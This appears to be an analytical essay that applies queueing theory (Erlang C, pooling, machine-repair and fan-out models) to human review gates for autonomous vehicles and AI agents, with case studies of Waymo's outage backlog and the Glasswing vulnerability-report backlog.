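Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself. According to the filing, the total includes stops for ordinary traffic and other causes, so it isn't a count of delayed answers.

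*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the Saturday of the outage, compared with six the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. A backlog that outlasts its burst would produce this pattern, but so would the gridlock, and the agency says the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage.

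A second queue formed on Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. At a city hearing in March 2026, summarised by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, Waymo said that the surge in requests had slowed both its remote assistance and its answers on this line. According to the summary, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, which fits Waymo's percentages. The summary's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis is probably the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

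These accounts show that requests arrived in a burst, a backlog formed and answers came late, but they don't say how many requests there were or how long they waited. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven driverless-vehicle companies, found that none would disclose how often its cars receive remote help. Without that figure, nobody outside Waymo can calculate its staff's utilization.

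Waymo's remote assistance system depends heavily on cars not needing help at the same time. The company's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If every car were on the road, the assistants could give each an average of 1.4 minutes of help an hour. That may be ample when cars need help independently. But if 829 cars in one city each needed 5 minutes of help in the same hour, they would occupy all 70 assistants.

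The backlog may also have created more requests, which Kingman's approximation doesn't account for. A post from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. A late answer to one car could therefore stop more cars behind it. Staff might also have needed to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard if they handle each request separately.

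Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also now tell cars that a region has lost power, so that fewer of them send requests. This is a way of changing the escalation threshold during a surge. In May 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo for more information about rider safety during disruptions. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records Waymo's answer, which covered incident teams, operational changes and messages to riders, and approves an expansion of its service.

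### How far the cars' requests resemble an approval gate

A self-driving car waiting to cross a dark intersection is in much the same position as an AI agent waiting to make a payment. Each needs a person to respond to its proposed action, while many other requests wait for the same group of people.

Waymo says its cars can use or reject the remote staff's advice, whereas a reviewer at an approval gate makes the final decision. The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds. Senator Markey's report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Being able to reject advice also doesn't shorten the wait for it. During the outage, the cars stayed where they were until somebody answered.

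Waymo's cars request human help when their software has low confidence, while many approval gates stop every action of a certain kind, such as payments above a set amount. Requests based on uncertainty are more prone to bursts because one unfamiliar condition can trigger them across a whole fleet at once, whereas a payment limit produces a burst only if many large payments fall due together.

Waiting is also more dangerous on a road, because a car that waits in an intersection can hold up an ambulance. An expense claim can wait overnight without blocking anyone.

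## Does it help to pool reviewers behind one shared queue?

A team of reviewers can keep a separate list of requests for each member, or share one list and give the next request to whoever is free first. Queueing theorists call the shared list a pooled queue.

### Idle reviewers and waiting requests

Suppose 40 requests an hour reach a gate with five reviewers, and the software assigns each request to a reviewer at random. Each reviewer receives 8 an hour, as at the example gate, and the average wait is 24 minutes.

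Each reviewer is idle 20% of the time and has at least one request waiting 64% of the time. The five queues are independent, so at any moment there is a 67% chance that a reviewer is idle while a request waits for someone else, which can't happen with a shared queue.

Software that sent each new request to the shortest list would avoid much of this waste. Some would remain, because a request already on one list couldn't move when another reviewer became free.

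### The Erlang C formula

In 1917 Erlang published a formula for the chance that every server is busy when a call arrives. It applies to the M/M/c queue, in which c servers share one line. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, uses it to model doctors who confirm diagnoses suggested by AI. In the notation used here,

C = [aᶜ/c! · 1/(1 − ρ)] / [Σ aᵏ/k! + aᶜ/c! · 1/(1 − ρ)]

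where the sum runs from k = 0 to c − 1, and

- C is the probability that a new request has to wait;
- c is the number of reviewers;
- a = λ/μ is the load, or the number of reviewers the work would keep busy without a break;
- ρ = a/c is the utilization;
- k is a number of open requests small enough to leave somebody free.

The terms come from balancing rises and falls in the backlog. Over a long period, the number of open requests rises from k to k + 1 as often as it falls back. It rises at rate λ and, while every request has a reviewer, falls back at rate (k + 1)μ. The chance of finding k + 1 requests is therefore a/(k + 1) times the chance of finding k, which produces the terms aᵏ/k!. Once all c reviewers are busy, reviews finish at a constant rate cμ, so each extra request multiplies the chance by ρ. Summing over the states in which all reviewers are busy gives the term with 1/(1 − ρ),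 and C is that term's share of the total.

While everyone is busy, the team finishes cμ requests an hour, so the line moves as it would behind one very fast reviewer. A request that has to wait at all then waits 1/(cμ − λ) hours on average, which gives

Wq = C/(cμ − λ)

With five reviewers who each handle 10 requests an hour, and 40 requests arriving an hour, the load is 4. The sum is 34.3 and the busy term is 42.7, so C, the share of requests that wait, is 42.7/77, or 55%. The team can handle 10 more requests an hour than arrive, so the requests that wait do so for 6 minutes on average. The average wait over all requests is 3.3 minutes. With separate lists, 80% of requests wait, and those requests wait 30 minutes on average.

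| Utilization | Average wait, five separate queues | Average wait, one pooled queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes | 0.3 minutes |
| 80% | 24 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| 90% | 54 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 114 minutes | 21 minutes |

The pool has a shorter average wait at 95% utilization than the separate queues have at 80%. With separate queues, the team would need about eleven reviewers instead of five to bring the wait down to about 3.3 minutes.

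Pooling also helps a team recover from bursts and absences. A lone reviewer takes 30 hours to clear the burst of 60 requests, because they can handle only 2 more requests an hour than normally arrive. The pool can handle 10 more, so it would clear the same burst in 6 hours, although everybody's requests would wait longer in the meantime. If one of the five reviewers is away for an eight-hour day and each has a separate list, the absent reviewer's list grows by 64 requests. In a pool, the remaining four would be at exactly 100% utilization, and their backlog by evening would average roughly 20 requests.

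### Why large pools can run at higher utilization

The number of reviewers a gate needs varies from moment to moment. If there were always a free reviewer, the number of reviews in progress would follow a Poisson distribution with mean a, so it would typically vary by about √a. A load of 4 varies by about 2, and a load of 100 by about 10. This suggests a staffing rule:

c = a + β√a

The constant β sets how much spare capacity the team wants. The table uses β = 1 and 6-minute reviews.

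| Requests per hour | Load, a | Reviewers, c | Utilization | Requests that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 33% | 2 minutes |
| 40 | 4 | 6 | 67% | 28% | 51 seconds |
| 250 | 25 | 30 | 83% | 25% | 18 seconds |
| 1,000 | 100 | 110 | 91% | 24% | 9 seconds |

Requests to the largest team wait less than requests to the team of six, even though the largest team has 25 times the load and only 5 times the spare capacity.

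Shlomo Halfin and Ward Whitt gave the rule its mathematical basis in 1981, in *Heavy-Traffic Limits for Queues with Many Exponential Servers*. Earlier theorems either kept the number of servers fixed while utilization approached 100%, or let the number of servers grow while utilization stayed fixed below 100%. Halfin and Whitt let both rise together so that (1 − ρ)√c approaches β. The chance of waiting then settles at a value between 0 and 1, about 22% when β is 1. Only the spare capacity should grow with the square root of the load. Total staffing, which Xiao's summary of the result says should grow that way, has to grow at least as fast as the load itself.

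The rule protects against random variation around a known arrival rate, but it gives a large pool little protection if the forecast of that rate is wrong. A 10% rise in requests takes the team of 110 to full capacity, while the team of six could absorb a rise of nearly 50%. A manager who follows the rule for a large team therefore needs a better forecast or extra reviewers.

### Reviewers who are slower outside their own subject

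These calculations assume that any reviewer can handle any request equally fast, which is false at many gates. Software teams often name code owners, people whose approval the hosting platform requires before anyone can change certain files. Companies may send contract terms to a lawyer and large payments to an accountant. If only one person may approve a request, it must wait for that person even when everyone else is free.

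Suppose the team of five lets everyone review everything, and switching between subjects makes every review 10% longer. Utilization rises from 80% to 88%, and the average wait rises from 3.3 minutes to about 8. If reviews take about 18.5% longer, the average wait reaches 24 minutes, the same as with separate queues. If they take 25% longer, utilization reaches 100% and the backlog grows without limit.

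The loss is smaller if reviewers slow down only on unfamiliar material. With five subjects of equal size, one request in five still reaches its own specialist by chance. The average wait is about 6.5 minutes if the other four take 10% longer to review, and about 32 minutes if they take 25% longer. Separate queues become faster than the pool when the slowdown reaches roughly 23%.

Less busy teams can tolerate a larger slowdown in reviews. At 50% utilization, pooling would cut the average wait from 6 minutes to about 1 minute even if every review took 25% longer.

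A manager can estimate the slowdown by comparing how long owners and non-owners take to review similar changes. The comparison should use active review time, since the time between opening and approving a request includes the wait.

### Quick and slow requests in one line

Pooling can also lengthen waits when every reviewer is equally skilled but some requests take much longer than others. In *Resource Sharing For Efficiency in Traffic Systems*, Smith and Whitt (1981) proved that combining separate systems is more efficient when they have the same distribution of service times, but warned that combining systems with different distributions may do harm.

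*To Pool or Not to Pool in Call Centers* (van Dijk and van der Sluis, 2008) gives an example with two agents. One receives 50 one-minute calls an hour and the other receives 5 ten-minute calls, so each is busy 83% of the time. With separate queues, short calls wait 2.5 minutes on average and long ones 25, for an overall average of 4.55. When the agents share one queue, the average wait is 6.15 minutes for both types of call.

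With a shared queue, no agent is idle while a call waits, but two long calls can occupy both agents and delay the short ones. Short calls are 91% of the total, so their extra delay outweighs the large gain for the long calls.

For two agents with equal workloads and a fixed duration for each type of call, van Dijk and van der Sluis derive an approximate ratio between the pooled and separate waits:

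[(k + 1)²/4k] · [ρ/(1 + ρ)]

Here k is the length of a long call divided by the length of a short one. The factor containing ρ is the gain from pooling identical work, and the factor containing k is the loss from mixing long and short calls. At 80% utilization, pooling raises the average wait once long calls last about seven times as long as short ones. Review times at an approval gate can easily differ by more than that, for example when some requests need 40 seconds and others an hour.

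The disadvantage of pooling shrinks slowly as teams grow. In van Dijk and van der Sluis's simulations at 90% utilization with a ratio of ten, pooling two groups of five agents raised the average wait from 1.41 to 1.76 minutes. Pooled and separate groups had equal waits at about 20 agents per group, and pooling gave shorter waits at 50.

There is no fixed limit on how much pooling different types of task can lengthen waits. In *On Pooling in Queueing Networks*, Mandelbaum and Reiman construct cases in which one type of task becomes ever rarer and longer while its total workload stays the same. These tasks rarely delay anything when they have their own queue, but in a shared queue they hold up all the other tasks, and the ratio of pooled to separate waits grows without bound. Their main model merges the servers into a single faster one, so its results can't be used as numerical estimates for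 a team whose members work in parallel.

The harm from pooling depends on the order of service. Mandelbaum and Reiman point out that if the merged server is allowed to interrupt long tasks, a pooled system can always do at least as well as separate queues, because it can imitate them. Human reviewers can also interrupt an hour-long review, but they need time to pick it up again.

### Whether people work more slowly in a shared queue

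Pooling might also change how fast people work. People tend to put less effort into work that a group shares, which psychologists call social loafing. A reviewer who slows down on a shared queue leaves more work for colleagues, instead of having to clear it all alone as they would with a separate queue.

In *Humans Are Not Machines* (2018), Masha Shunko, Julie Niederhoff and Yaroslav Rosokha tested pooling with a simulated supermarket. Each participant worked beside three computer-controlled cashiers and processed carts by moving five sliders to match the prices of five items. Customers either formed one line or joined the shortest of four. In the online version, 113 participants could see the lines and received flat pay. The median time per cart was 15.63 seconds with separate lines and 18.00 seconds with a single line, or 15% longer.

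A later project, *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science*, retested the main results of ten prominent papers, including this one. *Replication Report for "Humans Are Not Machines"* (Long, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes two online replications, with 246 and 252 participants. In one, the median time was 21.72 seconds with separate lines and 21.94 seconds with a single line. In the other, the medians were 24.60 and 24.24 seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant.

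In *Reflection on the Replication Report for "Humans Are Not Machines"*, Shunko, Niederhoff and Rosokha (2022) stand by their finding. They note that the new participants were much slower, which would have produced longer lines, and suggest that the effect may disappear under heavy load. A rough calculation from the median times gives a utilization of 86% to 88% in the original and 93% to 95% in the repetitions. Their explanation is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the original load was already high. If they are right, the slowdown would be weakest at the busiest gates, where pooling saves the most time.

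*Impact of Queue Configuration on Service Time* (Wang and Zhou) matched checkout records with video of the lines at a Shanghai supermarket that had both shared queues and separate lines for each cashier. At equal line lengths, service took 10.7% longer in shared queues. The overall increase was 6.86%, because shared queues were longer and cashiers worked faster when more people were waiting. Unlike requests at an approval gate, customers chose which line to join. But the cashiers had little control over the work itself, so differences in effort are a more plausible explanation than better organisation.

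If reviews in the five-person pool took 6.86% longer, the average wait would rise from 3.3 minutes to about 6. Even the 15% slowdown from the original online experiment would raise it to about 14 minutes, compared with 24 minutes for separate queues. Loafing on this scale would reduce the benefit of pooling at the example gate but wouldn't remove it.

*The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* (Song, Tucker and Murrell, 2013) found a larger effect in a hospital. It analysed 231,081 visits to an emergency department in northern California between 2007 and 2010. Until August 2008, patients in the main area waited in a common queue, and a nurse assigned each one a physician once a bed was free. After that, the nurse assigned the physician when the patient arrived, so physicians could see which waiting patients were theirs. The study compared the change in length of stay in the main area with the change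 in a nearby area for minor cases, which kept its old system.

According to the 2015 journal version of *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, separate queues cut the average stay by 17%, or 39 minutes for a typical patient. Only 4 of those minutes came from a shorter wait to see a physician, so most of the saving came after treatment began. The 2013 draft estimated a 10% reduction, which suggests that the size of the effect depends on the details of the analysis. The draft found no significant change in X-ray use or hospital admissions that would suggest physicians were cutting corners.

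The draft emphasised social loafing, partly because physicians discharged slightly more patients near the end of their shifts after the change. Wang and Zhou object that loafing cannot explain the result, since the nurse assigned patients in a fixed rotation, so slow physicians didn't receive fewer patients. The published version instead attributes the result to physicians' greater sense of ownership and their control over the flow of patients.

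This was not a clean test of pooling. Even under the old system, the next patient went to the next physician in the rotation, who might be busy, so the hospital lacked the main advantage of a pooled queue. The new system also gave each physician a set of beds and nurses to manage. The result is most relevant to reviewers who have to chase missing documents or coordinate with other staff. A reviewer who only reads a request and presses a button has less to gain from owning it.

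### Partial pooling

A team can get much of the benefit without making everyone review everything. If each pair of reviewers shares one list, the average wait at 80% utilization falls from 24 minutes to 10.7, nearly two-thirds of the reduction from a pool of five. Naming a second code owner for each set of files can therefore shorten waits considerably, provided both owners know the code well. If each is 25% slower on the other's requests, which make up half of the work, the average wait rises to about 29 minutes, longer than with separate lists.

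Requests can also move to other reviewers only when their own specialist is busy. Van Dijk and van der Sluis describe how ANWB, the Dutch motoring association, considered linking four regional call centres. With the centres separate, agents answered 73% of calls within 30 seconds. Sending a call elsewhere as soon as it had to wait raised this to 98%, but 60% of calls then went to agents who knew the region less well. Holding each waiting call for 28 seconds before sending it elsewhere raised the share to 96%, and only 20% of calls went to another centre.

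An approval gate could use the same method with a longer delay. A request would go first to the person who knows the subject, and the rest of the team would see it only if that person hadn't started reviewing it within, say, ten minutes. The right delay depends on how urgent the request is and how much slower the other reviewers are.

Rules based on the length of each line can solve the problem of mixing quick and slow work. In the best rule that van Dijk and van der Sluis found for their two agents, each agent takes the other's calls when their own line is empty. The agent for long calls also switches to short ones whenever at least three are waiting. The overall average wait falls to 2.95 minutes, compared with 4.55 for separate queues and 6.15 for the full pool. Both short and long calls wait less than in separate queues.

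Many organisations will have a large general pool alongside a few small specialist groups. *Optimal Workload Allocation in Open Networks of Multiserver Queues* proves that larger groups of servers should carry a heavier load per server than smaller ones. If both groups can handle a request equally well, keeping them at the same utilization therefore sends too much work to the specialists.

In rare cases, partial pooling can make the backlog grow without limit when one request needs several reviews. Mandelbaum and Reiman describe a network, based on work by Maury Bramson, in which one server does the first and last steps of each job and another does the many steps in between. Each server takes work in order of arrival, and a job goes to the back of the second server's line after every intermediate step. The backlog grows even though both servers have enough time for their work, because each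 in turn runs out of work while the other is overloaded. The network is stable if the second server instead does all of a job's intermediate steps consecutively. The example depends on a large number of steps and a particular mix of short and long ones, so few approval gates are likely to meet its conditions.

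## How much work gets through a gate that is full?

Pooling shortens waits, but it doesn't increase the number of requests a team can review in an hour. In the simplest model, an overloaded gate can't get through more than that number. A reviewer who takes 6 minutes per request finishes 10 an hour whether 11, 20 or 50 arrive. The rest join the backlog, which grows by 1, 10 or 40 requests an hour.

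Throughput, the number of requests finally approved or rejected per hour, levels off in this model. At some gates it falls instead, because reviewers spend part of their time on work that comes back or arrives too late to matter. If throughput has only levelled off, sending the gate slightly fewer requests shortens the line without changing throughput, but if it has fallen, sending fewer can raise it.

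### Agents that stop and wait

An agent at a blocking gate stops work until it has an answer, while an agent at a non-blocking gate submits its request and goes on with other work. A stopped agent sends no new requests, so a long line at a blocking gate slows arrivals.

Queueing theorists describe blocking with the machine-repair model, in which one mechanic looks after several machines that break down from time to time. At an approval gate, the agents are the machines and the reviewer is the mechanic. Suppose each agent works for 24 minutes on average between requests and each review takes 6. An agent that never had to queue would complete a cycle every 30 minutes and send 2 requests an hour. Five such agents would send 10 an hour, which is all the reviewer can handle. The ceiling is therefore reached at about

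N = (24 + 6)/6 = 5 agents

If every task and review took exactly its average time, five agents could take turns and keep the reviewer busy without anyone waiting. With random timing, several agents sometimes finish together, and at other times all five are working and the reviewer has nothing to do.

The balancing argument that produces the Erlang C formula also gives the size of this effect. When n of the five agents are at the gate, only 5 − n are working towards their next request. The chance of finding n + 1 at the gate is therefore (5 − n) × 6/24 times the chance of finding n. If an empty gate is given a value of 1, the relative chances of finding 0 to 5 agents there are 1, 1.25, 1.25, 0.94, 0.47 and 0.12. These add up to 5.02, so the gate is empty 1/5.02 of the time, or 20%. The reviewer is busy the other 80% and handles 8 requests an hour.

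| Agents | Throughput with perfect timing | Throughput with random timing | Average wait | Time each agent spends working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 an hour | 2.0 an hour | none | 80% |
| 3 | 6 an hour | 5.5 an hour | 3 minutes | 73% |
| 5 | 10 an hour | 8.0 an hour | 7 minutes | 64% |
| 10 | 10 an hour | 9.9 an hour | 30 minutes | 40% |
| 20 | 10 an hour | 10.0 an hour | 90 minutes | 20% |

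With twenty agents, an average of four are working, one is under review and fifteen are in line. A twenty-first would only lengthen the line by one and add 6 minutes to every agent's cycle. If a better model cut the working time from 24 minutes to 12, the twenty agents together would still get 10 answers an hour, and each would wait 12 minutes longer for an answer.

Blocking keeps waits short at moderate loads. When five blocking agents together send 8 requests an hour, each request waits about 7 minutes, whereas requests arriving at the same reviewer as a Poisson process at 8 an hour wait 24 minutes. However, on average, one of the five agents is waiting in the queue at any moment.

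If the gate doesn't block, each agent sends a request every 24 minutes, however long the queue is. Three agents then get 7.5 requests an hour through the gate, instead of 5.5 with a blocking gate. Four agents send 10 an hour, which is the most the reviewer can handle at either kind of gate. Five add 20 requests to the backlog in an eight-hour day, and twenty add 320. At a blocking gate, the excess agents would sit idle instead of adding to a backlog.

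Some gates block each task without slowing the arrival of new requests. Cloudflare's expense workflow pauses at the approval step, but a new claim can start a new workflow while hundreds of others are paused. The number of agents isn't fixed, so the machine-repair model doesn't apply and the backlog can grow without limit.

Non-blocking agents also risk building on work that hasn't been approved. If the wait is five hours, an agent that sends a request every 24 minutes will send about twelve more before it gets an answer to the first. If the first is rejected, the agent may have to undo any later work that depended on it.

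### How many robots one person can supervise

Robotics researchers arrived at the same ceiling by asking how many robots one person can run. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the fan-out. They define neglect time as the time a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction effort as, roughly, the time a person needs to get it going again. Then

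fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort)/interaction effort

With 24 and 6 minutes, the fan-out is 5, as in the machine-repair model. One of their methods for measuring fan-out is to give a person more robots than that person can use and count how many are effective at a time. In the example with twenty agents, four would be at work and one under review, which again makes 5.

Fan-out measures how many agents one person can handle at once, which can differ from how much work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time just by slowing the robot down. Agents that took 54 minutes between requests would have a fan-out of 10, but their reviewer would still finish no more than 10 requests an hour.

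Olsen and Goodrich expect performance to reach a plateau as robots are added, but warn that interaction effort rises with the number of robots because the person has to remember what each one is doing. This could turn the plateau into a decline. If keeping track of twenty agents stretched each review from 6 minutes to 8, the ceiling would drop to 7.5 requests an hour, which is less than the rate for five agents with 6-minute reviews.

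The position of the plateau depends on the task. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, relate the number of robots to each robot's activity time and interaction time. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood found a plateau at about eight robots in tests with simulated search robots. In the 2014 paper's own experiments, people steered large swarms of simple robots, and some tasks had no plateau.

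The basic formula ignores waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add it to the time each interaction takes:

fan-out = neglect time/(interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time in this formula includes time in the queue and time before the operator notices that a vehicle needs help. In a simulated military mission where one person supervised four unmanned aircraft, including these waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mostly because operators had lost track of the situation. Even in a highly automated version, where queues should have been short, this loss of awareness lowered capacity by 36%. An approval gate has the same problem when a reviewer is free but hasn't seen the notification.

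For software agents, the revised formula can be too strict. With five agents waiting about 7.5 minutes each, it gives a fan-out of 2.8, but going from three agents to five still raises throughput from 5.5 requests an hour to 8. The formula treats waiting as a failure of control, which makes sense for an aircraft over a hostile area, but an agent preparing invoices can usually wait without harm.

Designers still use the simple ratio. *FleetScape* (2026) chose the number of drones for a study by measuring how long interactions took and how often each drone needed attention, which was about once every 263 seconds. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning manual tasks would occupy one shared operator for 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It extrapolates from a single robot and notes that such averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waits.

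A robot may also choose not to join a long queue. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) models robots that weigh the wait for an operator against the risk of failing if they continue alone. This protects throughput when asking for help is optional, but an agent that continued without approval at a gate would be bypassing the control.

### Several gates in a row

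Many organisations require more than one approval, for example from a colleague, then a security team, then a manager. If each gate follows the M/M/1 model, accepted requests also leave it as a Poisson stream, so the next gate behaves as it would on its own and the average times add up. With three gates at 80% utilization and reviews averaging 6 minutes, a request spends an average of 30 minutes at each gate and 90 minutes in total.

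The slowest gate limits throughput. If the colleague and the manager can each handle 10 requests an hour but the security team can handle only 5, no more than 5 an hour get through all three. Adding colleagues would only lengthen the security team's line.

Sending a request to all three reviewers at once shortens the delay, because the total time is then the time of the slowest answer instead of the sum of all three. In the example, the average would be 55 minutes or less. But the second and third reviewers would spend time on requests that the first would have rejected.

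A popular rule of thumb predicts much longer delays. *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (apenwarr, 2026) gives the example of a simple bug fix that takes 30 minutes to write and about 5 hours if a colleague has to review it. The time grows to a week if a group of architects has to approve a design document, and to a quarter of a year if the work needs a place on another team's calendar. These figures are elapsed time, most of it spent waiting, and apenwarr admits to never having heard a theoretical basis for the rule.

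Queueing theory doesn't supply one. Each of the gates above adds 30 minutes, so a 30-minute fix takes 60 minutes with one gate, 90 with two and 120 with three. The first gate doubles the total time, the second increases it by half, and the third increases it by a third.

A single gate with 6-minute reviews can turn a 30-minute fix into a 5-hour one, a tenfold increase, if the reviewer's utilization is 97.8%. A second gate would need 99.78% utilization to increase the total tenfold again, and a third would need 99.98%. No team could hold its load steady enough for this, and by the relaxation-time formula the third gate would take centuries to settle at its average.

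Differences between the approvals better explain the steps in apenwarr's example. A committee that meets every two weeks adds an average wait of a week, even if it has nothing else to discuss. A design review also takes longer than a code review and more often ends in a request for changes. The rule may describe what happens when a decision moves up an organisation, but it poorly predicts the effect of adding a second reviewer of the same kind.

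The post's claim about AI is better supported. If an agent writes the fix in 3 minutes instead of 30, it saves 27 minutes of a process that takes about five hours, or 9%.

Rejections at a late gate increase the load on earlier ones. If the last of three gates sends 20% of its requests back to the beginning, each gate receives 25% more work. Gates that ran at 80% utilization are then full.

### Work that comes back

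The same arithmetic applies to one reviewer who sends work back for correction. If a share p of reviews ends this way, a request needs 1 + p + p² + … reviews on average, which adds up to 1/(1 − p). A reviewer who can do μ reviews an hour therefore finishes only

μ(1 − p)

requests an hour. At the example gate, that is 9 an hour if one review in ten sends work back, and 6 if four in ten do. The calculation assumes that a second review takes as long as the first. Shorter second reviews would reduce the loss.

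Returned work lengthens waits well before the gate is full. With 8 new requests an hour, each request spends an average of half an hour at the gate if none come back. If 10% of reviews send work back, the average rises to an hour across all of a request's visits, excluding time spent on corrections. At 15% it is two hours, and at 20% the backlog grows without limit. Utilization calculated from new requests alone would still be 80% in every case.

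In Bartolucci and Vivo's model of AI-assisted work, missed errors come back as repairs. They relate the model to what theorists call a feedback queue. They show that AI can let an overloaded team keep up with its work only if reviewing and repairing a draft takes less human time, on average, than doing the task by hand, and only if the AI handles a large enough share of the tasks.

Suppose a team has 60 minutes of attention available each hour, and 5 tasks arrive in that time. Each takes 15 minutes by hand, so the tasks need 75 minutes of work an hour and the team falls behind. With AI drafts, each task needs a 6-minute review, and one in ten later needs a 30-minute repair, for an average of 9 minutes. The team can keep up only if the average over all tasks is below 12 minutes, so more than half of them must go through the AI. If three drafts in ten needed repair, the AI route would also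 average 15 minutes, and the team would fall behind however many tasks it sent through the AI.

### Requests that go stale

So far, the share of work sent back has not depended on how long the work waits. But a request can become outdated while it waits. A price changes, a colleague edits the same file, or the customer solves the problem another way. *The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026) describes open-source projects where, after a certain point, many code changes are too far out of date to merge. OpenClaw, a project for running AI agents, had more than 2,500 open code changes at the time.

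If long waits raise the share of reviews that send work back from 10% to 40%, output drops from 9 requests an hour to 6, even though the reviewer does as many reviews as before. The lower output makes waits longer still, so the backlog can persist.

Suppose 8 requests an hour reach the gate and go stale if they wait longer than an eight-hour working day. The reviewer can finish 9 an hour while waits are short. Then a fault leaves a backlog of 100 requests, which is more than ten hours of reviews. The backlog shrinks by one request an hour, to about 92 after eight hours. By then every request the reviewer opens is stale, so output drops to 6 an hour and the backlog grows by 2 an hour.

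The normal load is the same as it was on the morning before the fault, when the same reviewer handled it comfortably, but waiting for the rush to pass no longer works. The gate recovers only if arrivals stay below 6 an hour for long enough, someone removes old requests from the list, or the team adds review time.

Expired requests can similarly reduce throughput when reviewers spend time on requests that expire before the review is finished, or on two copies of the same request. A request that expires unopened takes no review time, although an agent that resubmits it goes to the back of the line.

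A short deadline can reduce useful output almost to nothing. In Besanson's purchase-order example, software denies an order if nobody decides within 10 minutes. Suppose twenty non-blocking agents send a total of 50 orders an hour at random times, and one reviewer spends exactly 6 minutes on each, always taking the oldest open order. That order typically has about a minute left when the review starts, so more than 99% of reviews end after the software has denied the order. A reviewer who took the newest order first would finish about 96% of reviews in time, or 9.6 an hour. If agents resubmit denied orders, even more requests arrive for the same ten reviews an hour.

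Computer networks can fail in much the same way. Engineers call this congestion collapse. The network researcher Van Jacobson reported in 1988 that the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, a few hundred yards apart, had fallen from 32,000 bits a second to 40 in October 1986. Computers that received no acknowledgement in time sent the same data again, although the first copy was often still in a queue. The links were busy, but much of the traffic was duplicates.

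An approval gate has some protection that those networks lacked. A reviewer may recognise a duplicate in seconds, and agents at a blocking gate can't send new requests while they wait. But an agent programmed to retry after a timeout sends duplicates into the queue, much as the computers of 1986 did.

### The backlog of AI-found software flaws

Maintainers of open-source software now receive thousands of reports of security flaws found by AI. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to search important software for flaws. The company publishes a dashboard of its open-source findings and a ledger listing each finding it has reported or plans to report.

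Outside security firms check whether some of the reported flaws are real before the project's maintainers assess the reports and write fixes. This resembles two gates in a row, although writing a fix takes far more work than approving something. Other findings go straight to the maintainers.

As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 candidate flaws. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, and 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had gone to maintainers. Another 3,225 candidates had gone to maintainers without the independent check. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step and says limited capacity has left many confirmed flaws unreported.

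Earlier snapshots show how the totals changed. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) is a post to a security mailing list that copies the figures for 22 May. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) records those for early September. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, and also wrote its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

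| | May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | not given | 202 | 217 |

Between May and November, the number of reported flaws without a patch roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460. Reports came in at about 21 a day and patches at about 3. The patch rate was roughly 3 or 4 a day before and after early September, although the number of reports more than doubled in the later period.

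A full gate could produce this pattern, but so could a gate with a long delay. About half of the reports were less than two months old in November, and Anthropic's policy gave maintainers 90 days before it published details. The company calls patches a lagging indicator. Dividing the 4,460 unpatched flaws by 3 a day would suggest a wait of about four years, but Little's law doesn't support that estimate because the backlog was growing fast.

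VulnCheck gives a harsher reading, emphasising that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, while the dashboard gained 208 patches. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, the figures differ because the dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, while VulnCheck counts only ledger entries with the status "fixed". The dashboard figure is the better measure of repairs, although it comes from the company whose project is being judged.

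Counting patches also understates how much maintainers get done, since rejecting a report takes work too. According to VulnCheck, the project behind the data-transfer tool curl had published 34 reports from Anthropic. Its maintainers had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and had yet to assess the other nine. They had therefore dealt with 25 reports, but at most six of those could be counted as patched vulnerabilities.

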